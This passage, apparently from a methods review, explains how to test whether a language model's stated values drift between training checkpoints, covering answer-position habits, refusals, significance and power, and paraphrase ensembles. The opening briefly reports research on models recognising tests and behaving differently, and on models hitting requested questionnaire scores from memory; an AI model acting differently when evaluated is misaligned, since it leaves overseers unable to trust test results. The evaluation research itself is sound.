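It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's answers. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) directly altered the activations linked to test awareness and found significant effects on safety behaviour, though the effects varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, but it studied the behaviour of just one model in depth. Neither paper used a value survey.

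Well-known questionnaires are a particular risk. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models had memorised parts of common inventories and how to score them. When asked to produce a particular score, the more advanced models missed it by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points per question. Newly written questions reduce this risk, which is partly why Jung and colleagues wrote new versions of their questions.

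### Checks for a changed habit

Researchers can check for these problems without a large sample of models. The simplest check is to repeat the survey at both checkpoints with the options reversed, and again with different labels. If the drift has the same direction and a similar size in every version, a new preference for a position or label is unlikely to explain it. In the example at the start of this section, the two orders gave +15 and −15, which would reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues found that their models' scores changed considerably when letters replaced numbers, even though every option stayed in its place, so the check should include relabelling as well.

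Control questions measure the habit directly. They use the same layout and labels as the survey but have no value content, and the correct answer appears equally often in each position. If the later checkpoint chooses number 1 much more often on these questions too, its value score is suspect. Easy questions make poor controls because a model that is sure of the answer will usually choose it whatever its position. WinoGrande worked well partly because the opinion-trained models got only about 54 per cent of it right in the numbered format, which is close to guessing. The habit may likewise be stronger or weaker on questions about abortion than on control questions, so subtracting the control bias from a value score is risky.

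Refusals, neutral answers and replies that the scoring program could not read should each be reported separately at each checkpoint. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* calculates score differences only for questions with a valid answer in both conditions, and uses a separate McNemar-type test to check whether one condition produces more missing answers. The test compares the number of questions answered only in the first condition with the number answered only in the second. In the refusal example those numbers would be 30 and 0, so the test would detect the increase in refusals even though the stated opinions had not changed.

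### When the habit matters in itself

Not everyone would call these changes false drift. A user who asks whether abortion should be legal and gets a refusal has no answer, whatever the model would have chosen on a survey. *Progressive in Principle* points out that if refusals depend on language, speakers of minority languages may have less access to answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) argues that tests which filter out refusals before scoring can miss a form of bias, because a model may refuse prompts about one group more often than prompts about another. Its refusal data come from a single small Llama model, so they show that this can happen but not how common it is.

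This argument supports measuring refusals, but not mixing them into a score for opinions. A developer who reports that a new checkpoint has become "more neutral on abortion" may lead readers to expect balanced answers when the model has mostly stopped answering. There is less reason to care about label habits, since few people number the options when they ask a chatbot about politics. But a preference for number 1 could still change decisions made by software that has a model choose from numbered lists.

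## Testing whether a difference exceeds the noise

If a value score has changed and the checks show no new answering habit, the change may still be due to chance. A significance test divides the change by its standard error, the typical size of the random error in it. By convention, a change is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because noise alone produces one that large only 5 per cent of the time. The test is reliable only if the standard error is accurate, and many published standard errors leave out some of the noise.

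### Comparing answers question by question

When Miller published a guide to error bars for language models in 2024, most test results came without any. One of its main recommendations is to compare two models question by question. Suppose support for immigration rises from 90 to 93 per cent on one question, from 20 to 22 on a second and from 55 to 59 on a third. The levels differ enormously, but the changes all lie between 2 and 4 points. A paired test looks only at the changes. An unpaired test treats the scores as if they came from two different sets of questions, so the differences between questions count as noise. The gain depends on how similarly the two models respond to the questions:

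variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

In Miller's example, two models' question scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, so pairing halves the variance of the difference. (The paper gives the reduction as a third because of an arithmetic error.) Combining pairing with repeated answers can bring a much larger gain. For a test of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

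When questions come in groups, the standard error has to account for the grouping. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that doing so tripled the standard error. The paraphrases of a survey question also form a group, so Kaplan resamples whole questions. A computer draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats and keeping all the paraphrases of each one together, then recalculates the drift. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the results is the confidence interval. Treating every paraphrase as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three.

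None of these statistics are new. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, consists entirely of methods that are decades old.

### The parts of a difference

Miller's formulas cover questions and repeated answers but have no separate term for wording. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, can handle all three because it divides random error by source, whereas older test theory puts it all into a single term. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) describes the two steps. A G study (for generalizability) estimates how much each source contributes. A D study (for decision) then calculates how precise other designs would be. The paper applies this method to 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese, which two people and seven language models had graded. The human scores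 were more reliable overall, and combining human and machine scores improved reliability.

For value drift, the theory splits each answer into these parts:

answer = overall average + checkpoint + question + wording + question × wording + checkpoint × question + checkpoint × wording + checkpoint × question × wording + residual

A wording here is a prompt template applied to every question. The parts with a multiplication sign are interactions. If a template raises support by 5 points at both checkpoints, the 5 points are a wording effect. If it raises support by 5 points at the earlier checkpoint and 8 at the later one, the extra 3 points are a checkpoint-by-wording interaction.

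When both checkpoints get the same questions in the same wordings, every part without "checkpoint" in its name is identical on both sides and cancels. What remains is the drift itself, the three interactions that involve the checkpoint, and the residual, which is mostly sampling noise. Averaging over more questions, wordings or repeats shrinks each of these errors, but only by the number of independent copies of it. A checkpoint-by-wording effect, for example, is shared by all the questions in that wording, so only more wordings can shrink it. The variance of the difference is therefore:

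variance = 2 × [v_CQ/n_Q + v_CW/n_W + v_CQW/(n_Q × n_W) + v_e/(n_Q × n_W × n_R)]

The first three *v*'s are the variances of the checkpoint-by-question, checkpoint-by-wording and three-way interactions, and v_e is the residual variance. The *n*'s are the numbers of questions, wordings and repeats. The factor of 2 is there because each checkpoint has its own set of errors.

Some studies give each question its own paraphrases, as Kaplan did with six for each of 30 questions. Wording effects then differ between questions and mostly average out as the number of questions grows. The effect of anything all the prompts share, such as the answer format, still counts toward v_CW. The formula also assumes that wording effects average to zero over many wordings, so it can't account for a bias that affects every wording in the same direction, such as a new preference for the first option.

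### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented, though not unrealistic. Let v_CQ be 0.02, v_CW 0.0009, v_CQW 0.04 and v_e 0.10, on a scale where support runs from 0 to 1. The second figure means that a wording typically moves a checkpoint's score by 3 points (√0.0009 = 0.03) beyond its usual effect. With 200 questions, the four terms inside the brackets, in ten-thousandths, are:

| Design at each checkpoint | Question | Wording | Three-way | Residual | Smallest detectable difference |
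|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, asked once | 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 0.114 |
| One wording, asked 20 times | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.097 |
| 20 wordings, asked once each | 1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.037 |

For the first design, the terms add up to 0.0017. Doubling this gives a variance of 0.0034 and a standard error of 0.058, and 1.96 times that is 0.114. The second and third designs both take 4,000 answers per checkpoint. Using them to repeat one wording barely helps, because the wording term stays at 9. Spreading them over 20 wordings reduces the smallest detectable difference by about two thirds.

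Suppose the researcher observes a shift of 0.05. This shift is well within the noise if the researcher used only one wording, no matter how many times the model answered, but it is significant if they used 20.

That verdict applies only to the two checkpoints. A claim about the training recipe also has to allow for seed noise. If a single run from a fixed starting checkpoint adds a seed variance of 0.0009, the total variance rises from 0.00036 to 0.00126 and the smallest detectable difference rises from 0.037 to 0.070. The same shift of 0.05 is therefore good evidence that this model changed but weak evidence that the recipe would change another model. Averaging four runs would lower the threshold to at most 0.047.

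Someone who cares only about these 200 questions in this one wording can ignore all three interactions, because they are then part of what the test measures. With 20 repeats, only the residual term of 0.000025 remains, and the smallest detectable difference is 0.014. A shift of 0.05 would clearly exceed the noise for that wording, but it would be little evidence of a shift in any other. Reports of drift rarely state whether they make this narrower claim or a broader one.

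The most common mistake is to use one wording and calculate the standard error from the spread of changes across questions. That spread includes the question, three-way and residual terms but not the wording term, which shifts all the questions together. For one wording asked 20 times, this calculation gives a threshold of 0.050 instead of the correct 0.097, and would report drift in 31 per cent of cases where the average tendency had not moved. Adding questions raises this false-alarm rate, to 71 per cent with 2,000 questions, because the interval narrows around a result that the wording has shifted.

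Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern with real data. In a simulation based on 4,676 contests between chatbots, one model judged the answers using one prompt. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. The usual intervals came reasonably close to that with 100 contests, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78 per cent of the time.

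### The power to detect a real shift

The smallest detectable difference is a threshold for the observed shift, which is the true shift plus random error. If the true shift is exactly at the threshold, the error pushes the observed shift below it half of the time, so researchers would miss half of the shifts of that size on average.

The chance of detecting a true shift is the test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. In a normal distribution, 80 per cent of values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. The true shift must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. For 90 per cent power, the figure is 3.24. In the illustration:

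| Design and claim | 1.96 standard errors | 2.8 standard errors | Chance of detecting a true shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, asked once | 0.114 | 0.163 | 14% |
| One wording, asked 20 times | 0.097 | 0.139 | 17% |
| 20 wordings, asked once each | 0.037 | 0.053 | 75% |
| The same, for a claim about the recipe | 0.070 | 0.099 | 29% |

Low power also exaggerates the shifts that reach significance. With one wording asked once, a true shift of 0.05 is significant only if noise raises the measured shift to at least 0.114, more than double its true size. If researchers publish only significant shifts, every published estimate of such a shift will be too large.

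Miller and Kaplan both use 2.8 standard errors to calculate the minimum detectable effect, so their figures are not directly comparable with thresholds based on 1.96 standard errors. Miller's example has 198 questions and two models whose underlying question scores correlate at 0.5. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Without any sampling noise, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 727 questions. Miller's paper gives 13.2 points, 7.5 points and 969 questions because of the error in the variance.

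Kaplan's test of whether models decline extra resources could detect a drift of about 3 points in a Qwen model that reasoned before answering. In the same model without reasoning, and in a Llama model, a drift had to reach 6.5 to 11 points to be detectable. The reasoning model gave the approved answer about 95 per cent of the time, so its answers varied little and a smaller drift was detectable. But a score that close to the maximum has almost no room to rise. In the other two cases, detecting a 5-point drift would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

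Comparing how often models give a rare answer requires a large sample. Kaplan calculates that a researcher needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to distinguish a rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent. One well-known test for misaligned behaviour has eight questions, so it provides only eight independent units, however many replies the model gives to each question.

A simple way to check the whole calculation is to compare a checkpoint with itself, as Kaplan did. In 2 of 40 such comparisons, the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero, which is what a 5 per cent false-alarm rate predicts. This check only tests noise that varies between the two sets of measurements. When Kaplan tested the same unmodified model on different rented servers, its scores varied by up to about 3 points. A self-comparison on one server would not reveal that variation, so the two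 sets should differ in everything that will differ in the real comparison, apart from the checkpoint.

### Where the variances come from

Researchers can estimate the four variances from a pilot study that uses more than one wording. They can fit a statistical model with a term for each source of variance or, more roughly, calculate the drift separately for each wording. In the illustration, with each question asked once, these separate drifts would have a standard deviation of about 0.057. If all the wordings show a similar drift, v_CW is small. With few wordings, the threshold of 1.96 is too lenient because the estimate of the noise is itself imprecise. For an average over five wordings, with the noise estimated from the spread between them, the correct threshold is 2.78.

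The largest source of noise differs between tests. In Messing's analysis of a general knowledge test, differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance in a model's average score, while prompt wording, including its interactions with other factors, accounted for 2.7 per cent. In a safety test, the choice of models used to judge the answers accounted for 44 per cent on its own, and the main effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Neither analysis measured drift, so these figures cannot be used in the formula above, but they suggest that the best design for one test can be wasteful for another.

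A D study can then find a good design before anyone pays to run it. For the safety test, Messing calculated that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

The estimates depend on what the pilot contains, and one faulty prompt can make a sound test look unreliable. Messing's fifth prompt for the knowledge test omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies broke off before the answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7 to 70 per cent.

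Averaging also removes only the errors that differ between conditions. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation in error. Much of the rest was common to all the models, so averaging over more prompts would not have reduced the error much.

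### Which published shifts pass

Bhatia and colleagues asked 50 questions per topic in one wording and sampled five answers to each. They did not estimate the variances, so any verdict on their results needs assumptions. Suppose that the variances from the illustration apply, that the 50 questions stand for the whole topic, and that the question format they have in common counts as a single wording. Then:

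variance = 2 × [0.02/50 + 0.0009 + 0.04/50 + 0.10/(50 × 5)] = 0.005

The standard error is 0.071, so the smallest detectable difference is about 0.14. That difference would be 0.11 if there were no shared wording effect, and 0.18 if the effect were typically 5 points instead of 3. For a claim about only these questions in this wording, only sampling noise counts, and the threshold is about 0.055.

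| Shift | Size | Beyond sampling noise (0.055) | Beyond all assumed noise (0.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, neutrality on immigration | 0.38 | yes | yes |
| SimPO, support for climate action | 0.27 | yes | yes |
| PPO, support for climate action | 0.20 | yes | yes |
| SimPO, support for immigration | 0.18 | yes | narrowly |
| Alpaca, support for immigration | 0.15 | yes | barely |
| PPO, support for immigration | 0.11 | yes | no |
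| DPO, opposition to climate action | 0.10 | yes | no |
| DPO, support for climate action | 0.01 | no | no |

The first three shifts clearly exceed the noise, as do the planted shifts of 0.84 and 0.90. But passing this test does not rule out other explanations, such as refusals or the base model's slightly different prompt.

The results for PPO on the planted data offer a partial check on these assumptions. When the preferred answers were supportive, the Llama model trained on WildChat changed its support by no more than 0.05 on any of the 11 topics, and typically by about 0.02. Eleven changes this small would be extremely unlikely if the standard error were really 0.071, whereas sampling noise alone would produce changes of about 0.03. The changes were probably this small because PPO hardly altered the model. Nearly identical checkpoints respond almost identically to each question and wording,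 so the interactions shrink along with the drift. The threshold of 0.14 is therefore too strict for checkpoints that differ very little, and the shifts of about 0.10 in the table could well be more than noise, though only testing further wordings could settle that.

One apparent replication in the same paper should not count. The paper's appendix lists identical drift magnitudes on every topic for the Llama and Qwen models that started from Alpaca. Two separate experiments with this much noise would not match to two decimal places every time, so one set of numbers was probably copied by mistake.

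### Testing each question on its own

An average can stay still while the answers underneath it move in opposite directions. If support rises by 30 points on half of the questions about immigration and falls by 30 on the other half, the drift is zero. Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when a therapy helps some patients and harms others. Since 1991 they have used the Reliable Change Index to decide whether an individual patient's score has changed by more than measurement error:

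RCI = (later score − earlier score) ÷ S_diff

S_diff = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), where SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SEM is the standard error of measurement, and SD is the standard deviation of the scores across patients. A change is reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied this to language models, with questions in place of patients. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions about physics, law, psychology and economics ten times each at temperature 0.7. The questions have correct answers, so the results measure accuracy, not values. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5.

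More than half of the questions could not reveal a difference between the versions because both always got them right or always got them wrong. Llama improved reliably on 34 per cent of its remaining 952 questions and got worse on 28 per cent. Qwen improved on 47 per cent of its remaining 652 and got worse on 39 per cent. Each average rose only slightly because these gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Neither average shows that Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law.

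Cacioli also scored the Llama models in the usual way, with one answer per question at temperature zero. This method missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, or 42 per cent, typically because the probability of a correct answer had moved without changing which answer was most likely. It flagged 329 changes, of which 83, or 25 per cent, were within the noise according to the index.

The index probably classes too many changes as reliable here. It uses one S_diff for all the questions, 0.085 for Llama, and the many questions with constant answers lower that figure. As a result, two more correct answers out of ten are enough to count as a reliable change. But if a model has an unchanged 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two correct answers about half of the time. Cacioli considers the analysis conservative because separate error estimates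 for easy and hard questions flagged even more changes, but the arithmetic for questions near 50 per cent suggests the opposite. Still, many of the changes are too large for this noise to explain. Among those classed as reliable, the median change was 50 points for Llama and 90 for Qwen.

Cacioli compared the totals with those produced by randomly relabelling the versions. Three of the four totals were above the 95th percentile of the relabelled results. The fourth, the 254 questions on which Qwen got worse, was below the 299 needed. The paper gives the number of questions that changed for Llama as 426 in some places, but its figures add up to 591 in others. The finding that changes went in both directions is more reliable than any of the exact counts.

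For value questions, a separate calculation for each question would be safer than a shared S_diff. When support is near 50 per cent, an observed 20-point change on a single question is significant with about 48 answers per checkpoint, but detecting a true change of that size with 80 per cent power takes about 98. Researchers should also avoid selecting questions for their extreme scores at the first checkpoint. Among the questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at most 20 per cent of the time, 163 improved reliably and none got worse. Some of this imbalance is inevitable, because a score near zero has little room to fall and a score that was low by chance tends to rise when measured again.

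### Lasting and passing change

With three or more checkpoints, researchers can ask whether a shift lasts. If support for a policy goes from 50 to 58 to 57 per cent, something changed and stayed changed. If it goes from 50 to 58 to 51, the middle score was probably a fluctuation. Sociologists formalise this with panel models, which follow the same people over several rounds of a survey. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, use an equation of this form:

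*y*ₜ = *α*ₜ + *ρy*ₜ₋₁ + *U* + *ε*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is a person's answer in round *t*, *α*ₜ is the general level in that round, *U* is the person's settled disposition, and *ε*ₜ is a temporary influence. The parameter *ρ* measures how much of a change carries over to the next round. If *ρ* is zero, people keep returning to the same baseline. Telling the two processes apart takes at least three rounds, because two rounds can't show whether a change persisted.

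Vaisey and Kiley fitted several versions of the model to 183 questions from a large American survey. Most questions appeared in three panels, which gave 536 datasets. A model with settled dispositions and no carry-over fitted best in 71 per cent of the datasets, and a model with lasting change fitted best in 16 per cent. The clearest lasting changes were in behaviour, such as owning a gun.

To apply the panel model to training, we would treat the questions as the people and the checkpoints as the rounds. Sampling noise would be easier to estimate, because repeated answers measure it directly. But each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, so any random change in the weights carries over to later checkpoints unless further training happens to undo it. This undermines the interpretation of *ρ*. Suppose each of 25 intervals moves a score by 1 point in a random direction. The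 score will typically end up about 5 points from where it started, since √25 = 5, and neighbouring checkpoints will resemble each other more than distant ones. A panel model would correctly detect lasting change, even though nothing in the data had pushed the language model towards either side.

Later checkpoints also inherit answering habits. If a model starts to favor the first option halfway through training, that habit may persist to the end, and the panel model cannot separate it from a lasting opinion. The simplest version of the panel model also assumes that change carries over at the same rate in every interval, but training often slows towards the end of a run. And because one set of weights answers all the questions, the questions are not independent in the way that survey respondents are. A panel of several training runs with different seeds would be a better match, with each run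 treated as a respondent. If the score rises and stays up in most runs, the training recipe is a more likely cause than a random walk.

### Many topics and many rounds

A 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to a single test. With 11 independent topics and no drift in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 per cent. Bhatia and colleagues saved about 12 checkpoints during training on WildChat. Testing all 11 topics at each checkpoint would take about 132 tests and, if there were no drift, produce six or seven false alarms on average.

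The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests. A shift then has to exceed 2.84 standard errors for 11 topics, instead of 1.96, and about 3.55 for 132 tests. Under the assumptions above, correcting for 11 topics would raise the threshold for the shifts that Bhatia and colleagues measured from 0.14 to 0.20. The rises in neutrality after WildChat and in support for climate action after SimPO would still exceed it, but the 0.18 rise in support for immigration would not.

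The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than a survey of many topics usually needs. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported shifts. The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*-th with a limit of 0.05 × *k* ÷ (number of tests), and accepts every shift up to the last one whose *p*-value is at or below its limit. Suppose the four smallest of 11 *p*-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.030, and the others are above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.0045, 0.0091, 0.0136 and 0.0182, so the procedure accepts the first three shifts, while Bonferroni would accept only the first.

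Tests over many checkpoints are not independent if they all use the same starting checkpoint as the baseline. If the baseline score happens to be 4 points too low, every later checkpoint appears to have risen 4 points more than it did, and the agreement between them looks like confirmation of drift. The baseline therefore warrants more answers than any single later checkpoint.

Picking the most extreme checkpoint exaggerates drift as well. If ten checkpoints have the same true score and independent errors, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Messing calculated that a developer who submitted 27 equally good versions to a public chatbot ranking and reported only the best would gain 56 rating points, based on a sample of 4,676 contests with one judge and one prompt. Averaging over five prompts and three judges reduced the gain to 32 points. The safest approach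 is to choose the topics and checkpoints before looking at the scores, or to confirm a surprising shift with new questions.

### Evidence that nothing moved

A non-significant result doesn't show that a model stayed the same, because with few enough questions no difference would be significant. To claim that there was no meaningful drift, a researcher has to state how much drift would matter, for example 5 percentage points in either direction, and show that the data rule out anything larger. An equivalence test does this with two one-sided tests, each at the 5 per cent level. The researcher can run it by calculating a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and checking that it lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05.

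Suppose the observed shift in the illustration is 0.01. With 20 wordings, the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.02 to 0.04, which supports the claim. With one wording asked once, it runs from −0.09 to 0.11, which is compatible with a substantial drift in either direction. Even with 20 wordings, the test would demonstrate equivalence only 68 per cent of the time if the true drift were exactly zero.

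A shift can be statistically significant and still negligible. If a test finds a drift of 3 percentage points with a standard error of 1 point, the drift is statistically significant, but its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.6 points, which is within the 5-point limits.

Kaplan reports a bound for every result that showed no drift. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 per cent interval. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered the Llama model's score by only 2.2 points, but the bound was 8.6, so a drift of 5 points remained possible. Among the reasoning Qwen models, the version trained on 75 per cent harmful answers was within 2.9 points of the version trained only on correct ones. Kaplan used 5 points as a working threshold in planning but settled on it as the reporting limit after the measurements. Fixing the limit in advance is better,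 because otherwise a researcher can choose one that the data happen to meet.

The bound applies only to the conditions of the test, and the same Qwen model drifted much further when it answered without reasoning.

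## Asking each question in many wordings and orders

A shift that appears in only one wording of a question is weak evidence that a model's values have changed. To reduce the effect of any one wording, researchers can ask each question in several wordings, known as a paraphrase ensemble, and average the answers. The average is only useful if the wordings all mean the same thing.

### Writing the wordings

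Researchers can write paraphrases themselves or have a language model generate them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses a typical instruction, asking a model for five versions of a question that preserve its meaning and avoid negation. The model refused to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 questions, mostly because of explicit or sensitive content. Refusals may be more common in a survey about abortion or racism, and writing the missing paraphrases by hand is better than dropping those questions.

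Some studies reword only the instruction around a question. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 11 instructions, such as "What is your view on the following proposition" and "Give your verdict on the following proposition", and leaves the political statements that follow unchanged. This rarely changes the meaning, but it doesn't test whether the result depends on the statement's own wording.

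Rewording the question itself is riskier. Here are four versions of a question about euthanasia:

| Wording | Same meaning? |
|---|---|
| Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable? | original |
| In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable? | yes |
| Do you consider euthanasia morally permissible? | yes |
| Do you think that people should be allowed to choose euthanasia? | no |

The last version is about what the law should permit. Someone can find euthanasia morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it, for example because relatives might pressure patients. If training made a model more cautious about changing the law and its support in that version fell by 20 points, the average over the four versions would fall by 5 points, even though the model's moral view hadn't changed.

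Messing requires all versions of a prompt to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Even small differences in format can change the results. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), adding verbal labels to the ends of a scale moved the measured political divide closer to the human one in all six comparisons, so versions with and without such labels don't belong in the same ensemble.

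### Checking that the meaning survives

The most direct way to check that two wordings ask the same question is to ask people. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had annotators judge whether about 1,250 pairs of factual and mathematical questions asked exactly the same thing, and reported 92 to 98 per cent agreement, depending on the dataset. Value questions are harder to judge, because raters can miss a difference that doesn't matter to them. A rater who thinks everything morally acceptable should be legal may see no problem with the fourth version above. It helps to ask raters whether a reasonable person could answer yes to one version and no to the other.

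A little variation between wordings is normal, since people may also answer two versions differently even if they consider them equivalent. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines reduced agreement between human annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Back-translation means translating a paraphrase into another language and back, then comparing the result with the original question. It can expose a lost "not" or a changed subject. But translation software often replaces unusual phrasing with something more common, which can hide a real difference or create one that the paraphrase didn't have.

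Models can check paraphrases too. Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that shared at least 80 per cent of its words with the original. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini whether both versions requested the same information, and used a separate model to test whether each implied the other. The separate model was a useful safeguard because GPT-4.1-mini had also written the paraphrases and could easily have missed its own mistakes.

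Paraphrases that pass such checks can still produce different answers. Subasic and colleagues tested prompts that tell a model how to rate text. Three models judged the paraphrases to be 79 to 84 per cent similar on average, but a standard measure of similarity in meaning hardly predicted whether two versions produced the same ratings (correlation −0.11). The researchers conclude that models react to superficial wording. However, in one of their example pairs, one prompt asks whether a reply is "understandable" and the other asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A difficult text can be understandable without being easy, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in meaning that the checks missed.

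Researchers shouldn't reject a paraphrase because the checkpoint they are testing answers it differently. That would make the ensemble look steady by removing the variation it is supposed to measure. It is better to repeat the analysis without the doubtful paraphrases. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) repeated its analysis on only the 7 of its 20 items that had the top equivalence rating, and both of its main findings held.

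### Combining wordings with orders and labels

The next step is to combine every wording with several option orders and sets of labels. Three wordings, two orders and two sets of labels give 12 prompts per question, or 2,400 prompts for 200 questions. Four options with no natural order can be arranged in 24 ways, but four rotations are enough to put each option in each position once. A scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" should appear only forwards and backwards, because a shuffled scale is confusing.

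Long lists need random orders. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose from 200 constraints for writing a story and shuffled the list for every run. In a drift study, it is best to save those orders and reuse them at the later checkpoint.

Averaging over both orders removes a position effect that always adds the same number of points. It doesn't fully remove a habit of sometimes picking the first option regardless of its content. Suppose a model does this in a share *h* of cases and otherwise says yes with probability *s*:

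yes listed first: (1 − *h*)*s* + *h*

yes listed second: (1 − *h*)*s*

average: (1 − *h*)*s* + *h*/2

If *s* is 0.80 at both checkpoints but *h* rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the average falls from 0.77 to 0.68. The model seems to have become more moderate, although only its habit has changed. The gap between the two orders equals *h*, so a researcher can recover *s* by subtracting *h*/2 from the average and dividing by 1 − *h*. This correction depends on the habit having this simple form, but a large change in the gap is a warning sign even when the habit is more complicated.

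Kamal and colleagues recommend reporting the effects of wording separately from those of labels and layout, because an answer that changes under a faithful paraphrase gives more reason to doubt the stance than one that changes with the labels or layout.

### Fixing the set in advance

Researchers should choose the wordings, orders and labels before they see any scores, or they may keep the prompts that show the drift they expected. Messing cites a study of text labelling by language models in which choosing the model and prompt afterwards could reverse the direction of 68 per cent of the statistically significant effects.

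Both checkpoints should also get exactly the same prompts, even if a paraphrase seems equally good. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the official Political Compass questionnaire with a paraphrased version. Average answers to the 62 matched statements correlated at 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the language, but the models' political positions still differed between versions. A shift that affects every answer equally doesn't change the correlation, but it would look like drift if only the second checkpoint got the paraphrased version.

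### Every wording, or one at random

In a fully crossed design, both checkpoints answer every question in every wording. The researcher can then see whether a wording affects the two checkpoints differently, and whether that happens on all questions or only a few. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) crosses prompts with base and fine-tuned models in this way to estimate the effects of the prompt, the fine-tuning and their interaction.

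Each question can instead be given one randomly chosen wording, which it keeps at both checkpoints. This takes fewer answers than full crossing, where every question is asked in every wording. In the worked illustration of generalizability theory, spreading the 200 questions evenly over 20 prompt templates instead of using one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 0.114 to 0.081 without any extra answers. Full crossing lowers it to 0.037 but takes 20 times as many answers.

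Random assignment of wordings can estimate the average drift over all the wordings, and roughly how much the templates differ. It can't show why the answers to one particular question changed, because each question has only one wording. If support for euthanasia falls by 30 points, the fall may be specific to the wording used.

### Estimating many wordings from few answers

Some methods fall between these two designs. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which tests a small share of the possible combinations and predicts the rest. Its sampling procedure uses each prompt, and each question, about equally often. The simplest version then assumes:

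probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ)))

Here *θ*ᵢ measures how much prompt *i* helps the model, and *β*ⱼ is the difficulty of question *j*. On a large test of general knowledge, PromptEval could accurately estimate the distribution of scores over 100 prompt templates from about as many answers as two ordinary runs require.

For a value survey, the formula could predict support for a position instead of a correct answer, with *θ* as the amount a wording shifts responses towards support. But the formula assumes that a wording has the same effect on every question. If "permissible" raised support for euthanasia but not for gambling, the predictions for untested combinations would be wrong. Each checkpoint also needs its own values of *θ*, because using one set for both would assume that training never changes how a model reacts to a wording.

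Bayesian methods can account for wordings that are too alike. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical model that groups prompts with similar meanings, estimates one success rate per group and averages the groups. On prompts designed to make models misbehave, treating all prompts as independent, as is usual, overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

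Paraphrases written by one model may likewise follow the same few patterns. If 20 wordings gave only as much information as four independent ones, the smallest detectable difference in the illustration would be about 0.055 instead of 0.037, and an observed shift of 0.05 would no longer be significant. Getting wordings from several writers and models helps more than asking the same model for another 20. However, the statistical model that Llewellyn and colleagues describe assumes that similar prompts have equal success rates, so it would hide the differences between paraphrases that Subasic and colleagues found.

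*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) presents a method for choosing each new prompt based on the results so far, which takes fewer samples than spreading them evenly across prompts. In a drift study, such a method would be safer if used only to decide how often to repeat each prompt, because wording effects would no longer cancel if each checkpoint were given different prompts.

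### Mean, spread and worst case

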